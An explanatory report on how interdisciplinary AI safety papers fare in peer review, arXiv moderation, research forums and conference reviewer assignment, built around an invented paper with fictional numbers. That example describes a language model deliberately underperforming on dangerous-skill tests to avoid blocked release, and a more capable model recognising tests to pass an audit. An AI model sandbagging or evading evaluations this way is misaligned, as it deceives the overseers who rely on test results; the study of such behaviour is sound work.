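# Peer review and publication of interdisciplinary AI safety research

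## What such a paper contains and what peer review asks of it

In peer review, a journal or conference asks researchers who know a subject to judge a paper before publishing it. Conferences usually call these researchers reviewers, and philosophy journals usually call them referees. An editor or conference official relies on their written reports to decide whether to accept the paper. Most venues draw their reviewers from one discipline or a few neighbouring ones, which suits most papers well enough.

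In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) count a project as AI safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI systems. On their account, the field includes theoretical work on the goals of advanced systems, technical research on testing and interpreting models, and, increasingly, proposals for governing AI. Some papers do several of these things. Here, *interdisciplinary safety paper* means a paper on AI safety whose main claim depends on at least two of technical, policy and philosophical work.

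### An invented example

From here on, this report uses a hypothetical paper with fictional numbers as its example and calls it the deception-audit paper. Its authors are a machine learning researcher, a philosopher and a policy analyst. They start from the practical worry that a language model might deliberately do badly when its developer tests it for dangerous skills before release.

Their experiment gives one model the same 100 hacking exercises under three conditions. In the first, the prompt describes routine work, and the model solves 70. In the second, the prompt mentions that evaluators will block the model's release if it scores well, and the model solves 45. One possible explanation for the drop is that any mention of evaluators makes the model more cautious about hacking. So the third condition keeps the warning about release but adds that the evaluators already know the model's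 true score from an earlier test, so a poor performance could no longer fool them. Here the model solves 68.

The authors included the third condition because of how they define deception. They propose that a model deceives its evaluators when its output gives them a false belief about the model and the model produces that output because it will have that effect. This causal requirement distinguishes deception from error and from caution. If the model fails exercises in order to mislead, then removing the chance to mislead should remove the failures, and in the experiment it removes nearly all of them. The definition does not require consciousness or human-style intention, and the philosopher spends several pages defending that omission.

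The paper derives an audit rule from these two parts. A regulator should accept a low score on a dangerous-skills test only if an outside auditor has run all three conditions and the three scores are within five points of one another.

Without the definition, one reader will call the experiment's 25-point drop deceit and another will call it caution. If the experiment were cut, regulators would be asked to pay for a check against a behaviour that the authors have never observed, and the definition would add nothing new to a long debate about lying. The definition also depends on the rule, though the rule looks like the easiest part to cut. Stricter definitions exist, and the best reason to prefer this one is that an auditor who sees only the model's behaviour could apply it. That reason is much weaker if the paper proposes no audit.

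An objection to one part of the paper likewise affects the others. Harding and Kirk-Giannini report that many researchers think behavioural evidence alone will not be enough to guarantee safety, partly because of deception. A more capable model might recognise all three conditions as a test, do equally badly in each, and so pass the audit. This objection to the experimental design also undermines the rule and weakens the case for the definition, whose main attraction was that auditors could test for it. If the work were split into three papers, each would face only one of these problems.

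### What each discipline counts as a contribution

Reviewers everywhere assess a paper's novelty, which is what it adds to existing knowledge, and its significance, which is how much the result matters to the venue's readers. Many venues call novelty "originality". A result can easily be new without being of interest to anyone.

In machine learning, the usual contribution is a new method, theorem or empirical finding. NeurIPS, one of the field's largest conferences, asks authors to choose one of five contribution types, and reviewers interpret quality, clarity, significance and originality according to that type (*Reviewing Guidelines*, 2026). Under the "General" type, originality can come from a new task, metric or way of framing a problem, from insight into existing methods, or from a well-explained combination of known techniques. A "Theory" paper needs sound proofs but not experiments.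 A "Use-Inspired" paper must meet an existing need outside the conference and still be understandable to machine learning readers. "Concept & Feasibility" is for ideas too large for one paper to validate, and "Negative Results" is for findings that contradict something people believed. Both face a high bar. For example, showing that a linear classifier cannot separate a nonlinear boundary would not qualify as a negative result because, although rigorous, clear and important, it is unsurprising.

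The experiment in the deception-audit paper fits this scheme well, since the gap between conditions is a new metric. The definition fits less well, because the new definitions NeurIPS rewards under "Theory" are meant to be mathematical, and this one consists of English sentences and an argument for them.

Philosophy papers usually contribute a new argument, a distinction that others had missed, or an objection to an accepted view. The Australasian Journal of Philosophy's *Instructions to Referees* asks whether the submission achieves its aims and whether it is important for the journal to publish an article with those aims. The editors especially welcome comments on whether the paper has a strong and distinctive key idea, and they would rather have an underdeveloped paper with such an idea revised than lose it. They also warn referees against recommending rejection merely because they have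 thought of an ingenious objection, though an obvious objection that the author never considered may be grounds for it. The British Journal for the Philosophy of Science's *Information for Referees* asks about interest, originality, importance, competence and scholarliness, with the first three judged against what philosophers of science care about and have already written.

It is hard to know how closely referees follow such advice. A philosopher quoted in Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They’re Reviewing* (2023) complains that reports in his discipline give too much weight to the referee's own, often idiosyncratic, verdict on whether the argument succeeds. He would rather referees asked whether a well-informed reader with no settled view would become more or less confident after reading the paper. This is one person's impression, but the Australasian journal's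 warning about ingenious objections suggests that its editors have seen the same habit.

Policy research puts more weight on use. A policy paper contributes a workable and timely proposal or new evidence about how institutions behave. The novelty standards in Behavioral Science & Policy's *Editorial Policy* (2017) call for new policy recommendations or new evidence for policy makers, backed by rigorous behavioural or social science, and emphasise the novelty of the policy application. By that standard, a paper based on a well-known finding could be novel if nobody had yet drawn the policy conclusion. JPIE, a journal whose call for papers appears on the website of the Association for Public Policy Analysis and Management, seeks public relevance "rather than purely academic contribution" and seeks it while a policy debate is still live. The older *Journal of Policy Analysis and Management*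 (JPAM) looks for quality, relevance and originality in prose that a general audience can follow. Research institutes outside universities have moved in the same direction. RAND's *Standards for High-Quality and Objective Research and Analysis* (2022) date from 1997, and the latest revision draws greater attention to relevance.

A policy referee would therefore ask who pays the auditor, whether any regulator has the legal power to demand access to the model, and why the figure in the audit rule is five points. Referees from the other two disciplines would not think to ask these questions.

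### The steps of review

ICML's *Author Instructions* (2026), from the International Conference on Machine Learning, allow eight pages for the main body of a paper, and NeurIPS's *Main Track Handbook* (2026) allows nine. Appendices can run longer, but NeurIPS reviewers don't have to read them. Nine pages is little space for an experiment, a philosophical defence and a regulatory proposal, and whichever part the authors move to the appendix may not be reviewed. The Australasian Journal of Philosophy allows longer papers, but a 16,000-word article has to be good enough to be chosen over two good papers of 8,000 words each.

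Chairs or editors then check the submission before any reviewer sees it, and a rejection at this point is called a desk rejection. Conferences mostly check whether the paper follows their rules. ICML automatically rejects papers that reveal their authors' names or break the format, and its *Peer-review Ethics* also lists violations of its conduct requirements as grounds for rejection. Philosophy journals judge substance at this stage as well. At BJPS, the chief editors independently read every paper and discuss it at a fortnightly meeting, where they either reject it or pass it to an associate editor, who may also recommend a desk rejection. Editors at the European Journal of Analytic Philosophy consider whether a paper has the potential to advance a debate in their field, according to the journal's *Instructions for Reviewers*. A philosophy journal could therefore reject the deception-audit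 paper as the wrong kind of paper before any referee reads it, whereas a conference would probably send it out and let the reviewers decide whether to object on those grounds.

The venue then assigns reviewers. At large conferences, reviewers "bid" by marking the submissions they would like to review, and the organisers match papers to people partly on that basis. Many reviewers are also submitting authors, and ICML requires each paper to nominate a qualified person who will review in return. A journal editor instead writes to individual experts, and BJPS seeks at least two. BJPS tells referees that the editors may have invited them to assess only one portion of a paper, with other people covering the rest. An editor with the right contacts could therefore send the three parts of the deception-audit paper to three specialists.

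Reviewers write reports and, at conferences, also give scores. The NeurIPS form has four ratings from 1 to 4 (quality, clarity, significance, originality), an overall score from 1 to 6, and a score from 1 to 5 for the reviewer's confidence. ICML's *Reviewer Instructions* (2026) describes a similar form and reminds reviewers to judge soundness separately from impact, since a correct paper may be modest and excitement doesn't make up for errors. Philosophy referees mostly write prose and recommend acceptance, revision or rejection.

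The authors' right of reply varies more between venues than any other step. At NeurIPS, an area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews and recommends a decision, first writes the authors a provisional summary of the points that could change the outcome. The authors answer each review in up to 10,000 characters, then discuss the paper with the reviewers and area chair, who afterwards continue without them. The authors may explain their work and report new results, but they may not submit a revised paper. Journals allow revision, sometimes over months. If a reviewer finds a flaw in the definition of deception, the authors can rewrite the section and send it back to the same reviewer, whereas at a conference they could only promise to fix it.

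The last step is the decision. Area chairs at NeurIPS settle their recommendations with more senior chairs, and an area chair who wants to overrule unanimous reviewers has to write a justification as thorough as a full review. At journals, editors make the decision with advice from referees. Under ICML's tentative 2026 timetable, the whole process was scheduled to take about three months, from a submission deadline of 28 January to notification on 30 April.

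NISO's *Standard Terminology for Peer Review* (2023), an American standard for journals, defines review as "double anonymized" when authors and reviewers do not know each other's identities, and "triple anonymized" when the deciding editor does not know them either. It also has terms for who talks to whom during review and which documents the journal publishes afterwards. Two journals can describe their procedures in identical terms and still judge papers by quite different criteria, because the standard has no terms for what reviewers assess, such as novelty or rigour. The working group found these approaches too poorly defined.

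### Conferences, journals and preprint servers

Much of the prestige in machine learning comes from publishing at conferences, while philosophy and policy researchers publish mainly in journals. The organisers of the planned Alignment journal, a venue for research on making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, list the main differences. Conferences meet in person, handle papers in batches, and set deadlines that push authors and reviewers to work fast, while journals can take submissions all year and look for reviewers anywhere. Conferences also expect an author to attend, and NeurIPS reserves the right to revoke a paper's acceptance if no author registers and presents it in person.

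An archival venue publishes the version of record, which the authors may not publish again elsewhere. The major conferences and nearly all journals are archival. Many workshops, the smaller meetings that run alongside conferences, are not, so authors can present a draft at one and submit the same work to NeurIPS later. NeurIPS also treats any other archival submission by overlapping authors as prior work, and if publishing one paper would make the other too incremental, it may reject both. This rule mainly targets authors who cut one result into several near-identical papers, but it could also affect the deception-audit paper if it were split. If its authors sent the definition to a philosophy journal and the experiment to NeurIPS, the conference could judge the experiment as if the definition were already known.

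A preprint is a paper that its authors make public before, or without, peer review. Preprint servers moderate submissions, checking their topic, type and minimum scholarly quality. In its *Moderation Policy*, SocArXiv, a server for the social sciences, promises a decision within about three days when volume permits and states that its moderators neither conduct peer review nor evaluate papers thoroughly. The larger server arXiv also moderates submissions, but for computer science position papers (papers that argue for a view) it now relies on outside peer review as a filter, according to the AI news site The Decoder.

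### Why formal publication matters

A preprint can reach readers within days, so authors who put up with months of review must want something else from it, such as career advancement. The organisers of the Alignment journal argue that workshops do not provide the formal publications that researchers need for this, and that universities regard the scrutiny papers get on online forums as informal. They hope a selective journal would show funders and others outside the field which alignment results are the strongest. They add that peer-reviewed research is preferred to workshop papers in public communication about AI risk. These are the judgements of people founding a journal, and they give no figures on what governments or newspapers cite.

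Harding and Kirk-Giannini similarly argue, more broadly, that the boundaries of a discipline affect which researchers the public treats as experts and which ones politicians consult. They say this effect grows stronger once journals, conferences and funding bodies organize themselves around those boundaries. They base this on sociologists' work about academic life in general and do not measure the effect in AI safety.

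The claim is plausible for a paper like the invented one. An official who wants to adopt the audit rule probably cannot check the experiment and will welcome a sign that somebody did. But the official cannot tell from the words "peer-reviewed" whether any reviewer was competent to judge the rule as well as the experiment it is based on. NeurIPS publishes the reviews of accepted papers, so a reader could at least see which parts the reviewers discussed.

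## Preprint servers and research forums

The deception-audit paper can reach readers long before a reviewer sees it. Machine learning researchers usually share unreviewed papers on arXiv, a preprint server that opened in 1991 and holds nearly three million manuscripts, mainly in physics, mathematics and computer science. arXiv doesn't vouch for the results it hosts, but papers must pass several filters, most of which it has tightened since late 2025.

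### How arXiv handles a submission

The person submitting needs an endorsement from an established arXiv author in the same field. Until 21 January 2026, first-time submitters could skip this step if they had an email address from a reputable university or research institution. arXiv ended that exemption to slow a rise in fraudulent submissions, and now exempts only people who have already posted in the same section. arXiv has a separate rule for mathematics, described in *Math Endorsement*. An account there may qualify automatically if its owner has an institutional email address and has claimed authorship of a paper that a co-author submitted.

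Endorsing an author takes much less work than reviewing a paper. Endorsers should know the author or look at the paper, and should check that it suits the subject area, but arXiv does not expect them to read it closely or verify it. If the machine learning researcher submits the deception-audit paper, endorsement is a formality. A philosopher and a policy analyst without such a colleague would have to find a computer scientist willing to endorse them. In *Open Letter* (2026), an independent researcher complains that arXiv refused to make an exception to the requirement even after the researcher disclosed a disability. The letter gives one side of one dispute and doesn't show how many people the requirement keeps out.

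The submitter also picks a category, such as Machine Learning or Computers and Society, and can list the paper in others. Moderators may change the category or remove the extra listings. arXiv has no general philosophy section, and it may refuse work meant for readers it does not serve. It might therefore refuse the definition of deception if the philosopher submitted it alone.

arXiv's moderators are volunteers with the highest degree in their field. They do not conduct peer review, but under arXiv's policy they can refuse a paper for lacking originality, novelty or significance, which are close to the criteria NeurIPS gives its reviewers. Authors whose papers are refused on these grounds get no report explaining why. They can appeal, though arXiv sometimes requires that a journal accept the paper first. Under the same policy, authors should avoid extraneous political statements, and a moderator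 who mostly sees machine learning papers could mistake a proposal addressed to regulators for such a statement.

arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier and four times as many as in September 2016, and they generated almost 9,000 support tickets. In *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, Boboris (2026) announced a limit on every submitter from 1 October and called it a stopgap while arXiv improves its moderation tools. Each person may now submit up to two new papers per calendar month and have up to three active at once. The Insider (2026), a Russian news outlet, reports that rejected papers count towards the monthly limit and that a co-written paper counts only against the author who uploads it. The three researchers in the example could therefore split their work and each upload one part without reaching the limit. However, moderators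 have been complaining about artificially divided work, and arXiv may ask authors to merge similar submissions.

A penalty that arXiv announced in May 2026 is more of a worry for interdisciplinary teams. Authors face a one-year ban if a paper contains incontrovertible evidence that they did not check text from a large language model. Examples in the announcement include references to papers that do not exist and a chatbot's leftover offer to make changes (404 Media). After the ban, arXiv often accepts only peer-reviewed work from them, typically until they have posted three such papers, its scientific director told CERN Courier (2026). arXiv usually holds all co-authors jointly responsible, so a machine learning researcher could be banned for a year over an invented reference in a philosopher co-author's section, which she may never have checked.

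### The rule on review articles and position papers

On 31 October 2025, arXiv announced in *Attention Authors* that its computer science section would consider review articles (surveys of existing literature) and position papers only after a journal or conference had peer reviewed and accepted them. Authors must attach proof, and papers without it will probably be refused. 404 Media quotes arXiv's explanation that it was receiving hundreds of review articles a month and that LLMs had made them easy to churn out. According to The Decoder, other sections of arXiv may adopt the same practice, and research papers on the social effects of technology are unaffected.

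arXiv maintains that this is not a new policy, because it never formally accepted either type. Its list of *Policies for specific content types* does name research articles, theses, books and lecture notes as acceptable and has no entry for reviews or position papers, while opinion pieces appear among the types it typically refuses. Moderators had nevertheless let some reviews through. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, call the announcement a change in all but name, and they object that arXiv offered no figures to support it.

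The researchers used a language model to sort arXiv papers into reviews, which included position papers, and all other papers, based only on titles and abstracts. They then ran two detectors of LLM-generated text. One estimates the share of LLM-generated papers in a group from the adjectives the papers use, and the other, a commercial product called Pangram, judges papers one at a time. As a check, they ran both on computer science papers from 2020 to 2022, when almost none should have been LLM-generated. Pangram flagged none, but the adjective method estimated that 13.1 per cent of reviews were LLM-generated, so the researchers corrected its later estimates for this bias.

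After the correction, the adjective method estimated that 21.4 per cent of computer science reviews and 14.0 per cent of other papers from 2023 to 2025 were LLM-generated. For 2025 alone, it gave 28.2 per cent of reviews, while Pangram gave 43.3 per cent. arXiv was right that reviews are more often LLM-generated, but there are so many more other papers that, by the study's estimate, the LLM-generated ones outnumber LLM-generated reviews almost six to one. On both 2025 estimates, most reviews were not LLM-generated, so the rule delays or excludes a good deal of human work.

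arXiv's rule is poorly aimed if its purpose is to rid the server of LLM-generated text. It makes more sense as a way to save volunteer moderators time on papers that arXiv never promised to take, since moderators no longer have to decide which of several hundred surveys a month are worth hosting.

But the burden falls much more heavily on some fields than on others. Elazar and Antoniak classed 49.2 per cent of papers in Computers and Society as reviews, against 5.7 per cent in Machine Learning and 2.4 per cent in Computer Vision, and they found much higher rates for topics such as safety and education. They warn that Computers and Society could lose half its papers, though that is an upper limit, because authors can still post reviews and position papers that have proof of acceptance. They also argue that treating such papers as lesser contributions reflects the habits of fields that prize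 quantitative evidence, and that not all of computer science shares those habits.

Their study is less informative about position papers, which matter more here. They tested the classifier on papers found by searching for words such as "survey" and "overview" for one group and "results" and "dataset" for the other, so its high accuracy on those papers may not carry over to papers that argue for a view.

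In a blog post, Avasthi (2026) makes a broader complaint about both the peer-review rule and the new monthly limit. She accepts that arXiv is under strain, but she thinks supporters of open science are building journals by accident. She also thinks that how much time volunteers can spare now determines how much science enters the record each month.

### Which versions of the example paper count as research

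The deception-audit paper as written should pass as a research article because it reports an experiment with results, but other versions might not. The table below gives the likely outcome for each version in arXiv's computer science section, though the moderators could decide otherwise.

| Version of the paper | Likely type | Likely outcome at arXiv |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment, definition and audit rule | Research article | Ordinary moderation |
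| Experiment alone | Research article | Ordinary moderation |
| Definition and audit rule, no experiment | Position paper | Needs proof of acceptance |
| Definition alone | Disputable | May need proof, or fall outside arXiv's subjects |
| Survey of earlier definitions and audit laws | Review article | Needs proof of acceptance |
| Design for an experiment nobody has run | Proposal for future research | Typically refused in any section |

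The definition alone is the hardest to place. A philosopher would call it research because it offers and defends a new distinction. A computer scientist may see several pages of argument without data, which is roughly how Elazar and Antoniak describe position papers. They call them opinionated pieces that draw more on literature than on experiments, but add that this description comes from traditional computer science and does not hold for every discipline. As a limited workaround, the philosopher could present the definition as a criticism of someone else's, since arXiv accepts short comments on papers it already hosts, even when the comment could not stand alone as a paper.

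Poor framing could cause difficulty even for the full paper. Elazar and Antoniak worked from titles and abstracts because, as they understood it, arXiv bases its initial decision on them. A title such as "Regulators Should Reject Unaudited Test Scores" is more likely to lead a moderator to classify the paper as a position paper than "Measuring Deliberate Underperformance in Language Models", even if the text is identical. Policy journals would tend to prefer the first title.

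If arXiv won't take a version yet, the authors can seek acceptance first, for example through a conference's position paper track, or post it somewhere else. SSRN hosts working papers in law and the social sciences and would suit the audit rule. PhilArchive, the open archive linked to the philosophy index PhilPapers, would suit the definition. SocArXiv is another option for work with a social science argument. Universities also run repositories. After arXiv's announcement, the Stanford Digital Repository invited Stanford authors to deposit review and position papers and immediately get a DOI, a permanent identifier that others can cite. Any of these would establish a date and give readers something to cite, and authors aiming for the planned Alignment journal will need a preprint anyway. But machine learning researchers who follow new work through arXiv would be less likely to see a paper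 posted elsewhere.

### Review by comment

Authors may want criticism sooner than a conference can provide it. Many alignment researchers get it on LessWrong, a forum of the rationalist community, or on its more selective offshoot, the Alignment Forum. Readers comment on the posts that interest them, with no editor assigning reviewers, and authors can reply or correct a post the same day. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, which is mostly critical of the field's habits, credits both sites with detailed, good-faith discussion that is rare in traditional venues.

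Posting on a forum could work very well for the deception-audit paper. A commenter might point out on the first evening that a more capable model could recognize all three conditions as tests, an objection that would take weeks to arrive through NeurIPS review. The authors could then add a fourth condition with no sign of testing, run it that week and update the post with the results.

Research forums cannot make anyone read every part of an interdisciplinary paper. If a paper combines an experiment with a philosophical definition, commenters may all discuss the experiment. Readers then cannot tell whether the definition convinced everyone or no philosopher opened the post. A journal editor would at least have asked a philosopher to review it. It is hard to say how common this problem is, because the arguments for and against forum review rest largely on the impressions of people who use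 the forums or avoid them.

Access to the Alignment Forum also depends on different credentials from those universities use. Authors have to gain "significant trust" from existing members, and the site suggests posting a lot of good alignment work to LessWrong to earn it. The moderators say that doing alignment work professionally is not sufficient. The philosopher in the example could be well known for work on lying and still have to start on LessWrong.

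A good discussion there would also do little for the philosopher's career, since universities, as the Alignment journal's organisers point out, regard forum scrutiny as informal. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, wrote on LessWrong that the site's history of unsupported claims leads some established researchers to see its users as overconfident beginners. LessWrong also carries posts on transhumanism and many other subjects besides AI, so an official who follows a link to the audit rule may get a strange first impression.

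### Whether forums and preprints insulate the field

Transformer argues that AI safety researchers built a parallel system of training, funding and self-publication, and that their ideas get too little scrutiny as a result. Krueger collected the reasons safety researchers outside universities give for not publishing in ordinary machine learning venues. Some said they did not know how to write machine learning papers, some said they were too busy, and others said everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them. The last reason is the most worrying for an interdisciplinary safety paper, because the people who could find the mistakes in the audit rule are probably not among the machine learning researcher's colleagues.

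The Transformer article's most concrete example of harm comes from interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Researchers in natural language processing, an older field that works on similar systems, complain that newcomers from AI safety ignore mainstream venues and so reinvent existing methods. The article also cites a paper on "scheming", the idea that an AI system might secretly pursue aims of its own. The paper compares this research with studies of ape language fifty years ago, as a warning about researchers finding what they hoped to find. It notes that most of the papers claiming to see scheming were written by a small, overlapping set of authors who already think very powerful AI may be near. The deception-audit paper belongs to this line of work, and a referee who had never worried about scheming might well ask whether the warning in the second prompt simply confused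 the model.

The main defence of preprints and forum posts is speed. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which he compared to three years in other fields. ICML's 2026 timetable confirms the three-month figure. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center describes how someone who expects human-level AI within two years feels there is no time to stand around writing. Others doubt that formal review is worth waiting for. Reviewing in computer science is hard, unpaid and compulsory, and so many overworked reviewers have handed the job to ChatGPT that ICML extended its ethics page to condemn the practice.

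These replies justify posting early, but not skipping peer review afterwards. The large machine learning conferences consider papers that are already on arXiv, so researchers can share a paper this week and still get reviews in three months. Most of machine learning works this way. Adam Gleave, the founder of the research organisation FAR.AI, says that people have usually seen a conference's big papers on Twitter before it begins. Preprints alone therefore cannot explain why safety research is more closed than neighbouring fields. Better explanations are funding and the failure to submit work anywhere after posting it. Transformer reports that Coefficient Giving, a funder with roots in effective altruism, has put more than $205 million into groups working on advanced AI since January 2024. Transformer also discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

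The article is based on interviews and examples. It does not count how many forum posts later become papers or compare the error rates of reviewed and unreviewed work, so it makes the danger plausible without showing how large it is.

### What a search of the reviewed literature misses

Systematic reviews can miss work that stays unreviewed. Scholars and officials often use these reviews for an overview of a field. Researchers conduct them by searching databases according to fixed rules and then sorting what they find. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) conducted one for AI safety in *AI Safety for Everyone*. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two indexes of mainly peer-reviewed work, for papers whose title, abstract or keywords combined a term for AI with a form of "safe", "robust" or "align" and a word connected with building, running or retiring a system. They closed the search on 1 November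 2023.

The search produced 2,666 papers. To find influential work that the indexes had missed, the researchers also followed citations from 11 well-known safety papers (snowball sampling), which added another 117. They then read titles and abstracts, followed by full texts, and dropped papers that were not mainly about AI, gave no clear safety motive or applied only to one narrow use, leaving 383 papers.

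Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh's review included some arXiv preprints, found through snowball sampling, as well as peer-reviewed work. They say that their coverage of preprints was not comprehensive, that safety research often appears first on arXiv, and that they excluded LessWrong and the Alignment Forum.

Among the papers they kept, the largest group deals with noise and outliers, such as images that a classifier gets wrong because of small corruptions. They conclude that AI safety is much broader than preventing existential catastrophe and continues older traditions of safety engineering. The omissions barely affect the claim about breadth, which requires only that a large body of such work exists, but they matter much more for estimates of the topics' relative size. Researchers who worry about existential risk are the ones who have tended to publish on forums, so a search that excludes forums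 will understate their share of the field.

The search would have found the deception-audit paper if it had appeared in an indexed journal before November 2023 with "AI safety" and "model" in its abstract. If it had been an arXiv preprint, the search would have found it only by following citations from one of the 11 starting papers. If it had been a LessWrong post, the search would almost certainly have missed it, however carefully the commenters had checked it.

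## The main tracks of machine learning conferences

Unlike a forum, a conference has to find reviewers for every paper it sends out. The largest general machine learning conferences are NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), and their main tracks take ordinary research papers. The full deception-audit paper belongs in one of these tracks, while a version without the experiment would better suit a position paper track.

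### How a paper gets its reviewers

Authors choose a subject area when they submit a paper, which can affect who oversees it. NeurIPS tries to give each area chair papers from a single subject area, which helps keep decisions consistent. If the deception-audit team chooses an area such as language model evaluation, the area chair will probably know of earlier attempts to catch models underperforming on purpose. But she will compare the paper with other evaluation papers, few of which spend several pages discussing what a word means.

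The conference then has to match thousands of papers with reviewers, which is too much to do by hand. Conferences usually do this with software that scores how well each reviewer's expertise fits each paper and then searches for the assignments with the highest total score. The score can be based on the text of the reviewer's publications, their listed research areas and their bids.

In symbols, let $s_{pr}$ be the similarity between paper $p$ and reviewer $r$, and let $x_{pr}$ be 1 if the reviewer gets the paper and 0 otherwise. The software chooses the values of $x_{pr}$ that

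$$\text{maximise } \sum_{p}\sum_{r} s_{pr}\,x_{pr}$$

$$\text{subject to } \sum_{r} x_{pr} \ge k \text{ for every paper } p, \quad \sum_{p} x_{pr} \le u_r \text{ for every reviewer } r$$

where $k$ is the minimum number of reviews per paper and $u_r$ is the largest number of papers that reviewer $r$ can take. The software also sets $x_{pr}$ to 0 wherever there is a conflict of interest. At NeurIPS, for example, people who have written a research article together in the last three years may not review each other.

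Suppose 70 per cent of the deception-audit paper's text is about the experiment, 20 per cent about the definition and 10 per cent about the audit rule. Suppose also that the software rates each reviewer's knowledge of each part from 0 to 1, then calculates similarity by averaging those ratings, weighted by each part's share of the text. Five invented reviewers might then score as follows.

| Reviewer | Experiment (70%) | Definition (20%) | Audit rule (10%) | Similarity |
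|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning researcher A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.65 |
| Machine learning researcher B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.57 |
| Machine learning researcher C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.56 |
| Philosopher | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.35 |
| Policy analyst | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.19 |

If the paper needs three reviews, the software picks the three machine learning researchers, whose scores add up to 1.78. Researcher A, the philosopher and the policy analyst could together judge the whole paper, but their scores add up to 1.19. The formula adds up individual scores, so it doesn't lower a reviewer's score for knowing the same things as the others or raise it for knowing things they don't.

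The philosopher might still be assigned the paper if there were too few machine learning reviewers. Suppose a second, purely technical paper also needs three reviews, each reviewer can take only one paper, and only five machine learning researchers are available. Someone else has to write the sixth review. The software would assign the philosopher to the deception-audit paper, partly because she would be even less useful on the technical one.

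Bids could help too. If a keen bid doubled a reviewer's similarity score, the philosopher's would rise to 0.70, the highest of the five. But she would have to be in the reviewer pool already and notice the paper among thousands. The authors can't safely ask her to bid, because NeurIPS counts it as collusion when authors and reviewers secretly cooperate to get favourable reviews. The penalties include rejecting all their papers under consideration and reporting them to their institutions.

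The software may miss some reviewers' knowledge of philosophy. NeurIPS tells people setting up profiles on OpenReview, the website that handles its reviewing, that they don't need to list publications unrelated to the conference's topics. If the software relies on those lists, it could treat a reviewer who left out a philosophy paper on lying like any other machine learning researcher.

Reviewers are supposed to tell the area chair if they don't feel qualified to review a paper, but a machine learning researcher who understands most of an interdisciplinary paper will probably keep it. She can't ask a philosopher about the rest, because NeurIPS bans sub-reviewers and forbids reviewers to discuss submissions with outsiders. The conference can formally invite an external reviewer, and the program chairs, who run the process, can request more reviews even after the authors have replied. Either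 step requires someone to notice that the current reviewers lack the necessary expertise.

### What the review form asks

ICML asks reviewers to assess soundness, presentation, significance and originality, and encourages them to interpret the last two broadly. Under its instructions, originality "does not necessarily require introducing an entirely new method" and can also come from applying known ideas to a real problem or removing a restrictive assumption in earlier theory. As at NeurIPS, the experiment in the deception-audit paper should do well by this standard.

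Significance is a harder criterion to meet. ICML asks whether a paper advances "understanding, capabilities, or practice in machine learning" and whether researchers or practitioners are likely to build on it. NeurIPS asks, "Are the results impactful for the community?" An auditor is arguably a practitioner, so a generous reviewer could credit the paper for its audit rule, but a stricter one could object that regulators aren't part of the NeurIPS community.

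The definitions of the overall scores support the stricter reading. At both conferences, a 5 out of 6 ("accept") calls for high value or impact in at least one sub-area of AI, or moderate-to-high impact in more than one area of AI. If a paper is moderately useful to machine learning researchers, philosophers of language and regulators, only its usefulness to the machine learning researchers clearly counts towards that score.

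Reviewers can also misjudge a paper's originality. NeurIPS requires a reviewer who thinks a paper lacks novelty to cite earlier work, which protects authors from vague dismissals. However, a machine learning reviewer may not know any of the literature on lying. She could credit the team with a definition that philosophers have discussed for decades, or miss that it improves on theirs, and the rule prevents neither mistake.

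Reviewers can signal their limits through the confidence score, but they give only one score for the whole paper. At both conferences, a 5 means that the reviewer checked the details carefully, and a 2 means that the reviewer quite likely missed central parts. A reviewer who checked every detail of the experiment but skimmed the definition has to choose a score in between. NeurIPS also tells area chairs to judge the quality of the review instead of relying on this score, which "may be more a measure of personality". This is sensible in general, but it means that reviewers should state in the written review which parts they could not judge.

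Conferences sometimes look for expertise outside machine learning, mainly for ethics review. An ICML reviewer who flags a paper can ask for an ethics reviewer who knows about human rights or legal compliance, including the EU's AI Act. But these experts consider whether the research raises ethical problems, not whether a paper's proposed audit rule would work.

### Contribution types at NeurIPS

NeurIPS has tried to make its criteria fit different kinds of paper by using five contribution types, which NeurIPS (2026) announced on 16 April in the blog post *A choice of contribution types at NeurIPS 2026*. Reviewers use the same form for all five types and vary only how they interpret the criteria. Nobody can change a paper's type after submission.

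| Type | What reviewers should look for | Fit with the deception-audit paper |
|---|---|---|
| General | Sound, complete work with well-supported claims | Good for the experiment, with little guidance on the definition or audit rule |
| Theory | Correct proofs and appropriate assumptions | Poor, since the paper has no theorem |
| Use-Inspired | Methods and measures that suit a real need outside the conference | Plausible if regulators already want a check on low scores |
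| Concept & Feasibility | A highly novel idea with strong support, too large to validate in one paper | Risky because of the high bar for originality |
| Negative Results | A surprising finding with a deeper analysis behind it | Possible, but safety researchers may not be surprised that low scores can mislead |

"Use-Inspired" looks attractive because, under its guidelines, reviewers should consider prior work in other fields and expect new methods to be compared with commonly used approaches from outside machine learning. Reviewers of the deception-audit paper might ask how inspectors in other industries catch companies that cheat on tests.

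A philosopher might prefer "Concept & Feasibility", since its guidelines accept conceptual arguments, as well as empirical and analytical ones, as support for a paper's claims. The audit rule also fits the type's description of a proposal too large to validate in one paper, because a full test would need a regulator to adopt it. But a NeurIPS handbook from three days before the announcement describes this type as an idea with "preliminary results", whereas the reviewing guidelines require strong support and leave partly supported ideas to workshops. One of the blog post's examples, the 2017 paper on capsule networks, is also very different from a paper that offers an unusual definition in English prose, because it presented a new kind of neural network and tested it on images of handwritten digits.

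All ten main-track examples in the post are technical papers. The closest to policy and philosophy is a 2017 paper by Kleinberg and colleagues. They prove that a system for scoring people's risk cannot generally satisfy several standards of fairness at once. NeurIPS classes the paper under "Negative Results" because its contribution is a surprising impossibility proof.

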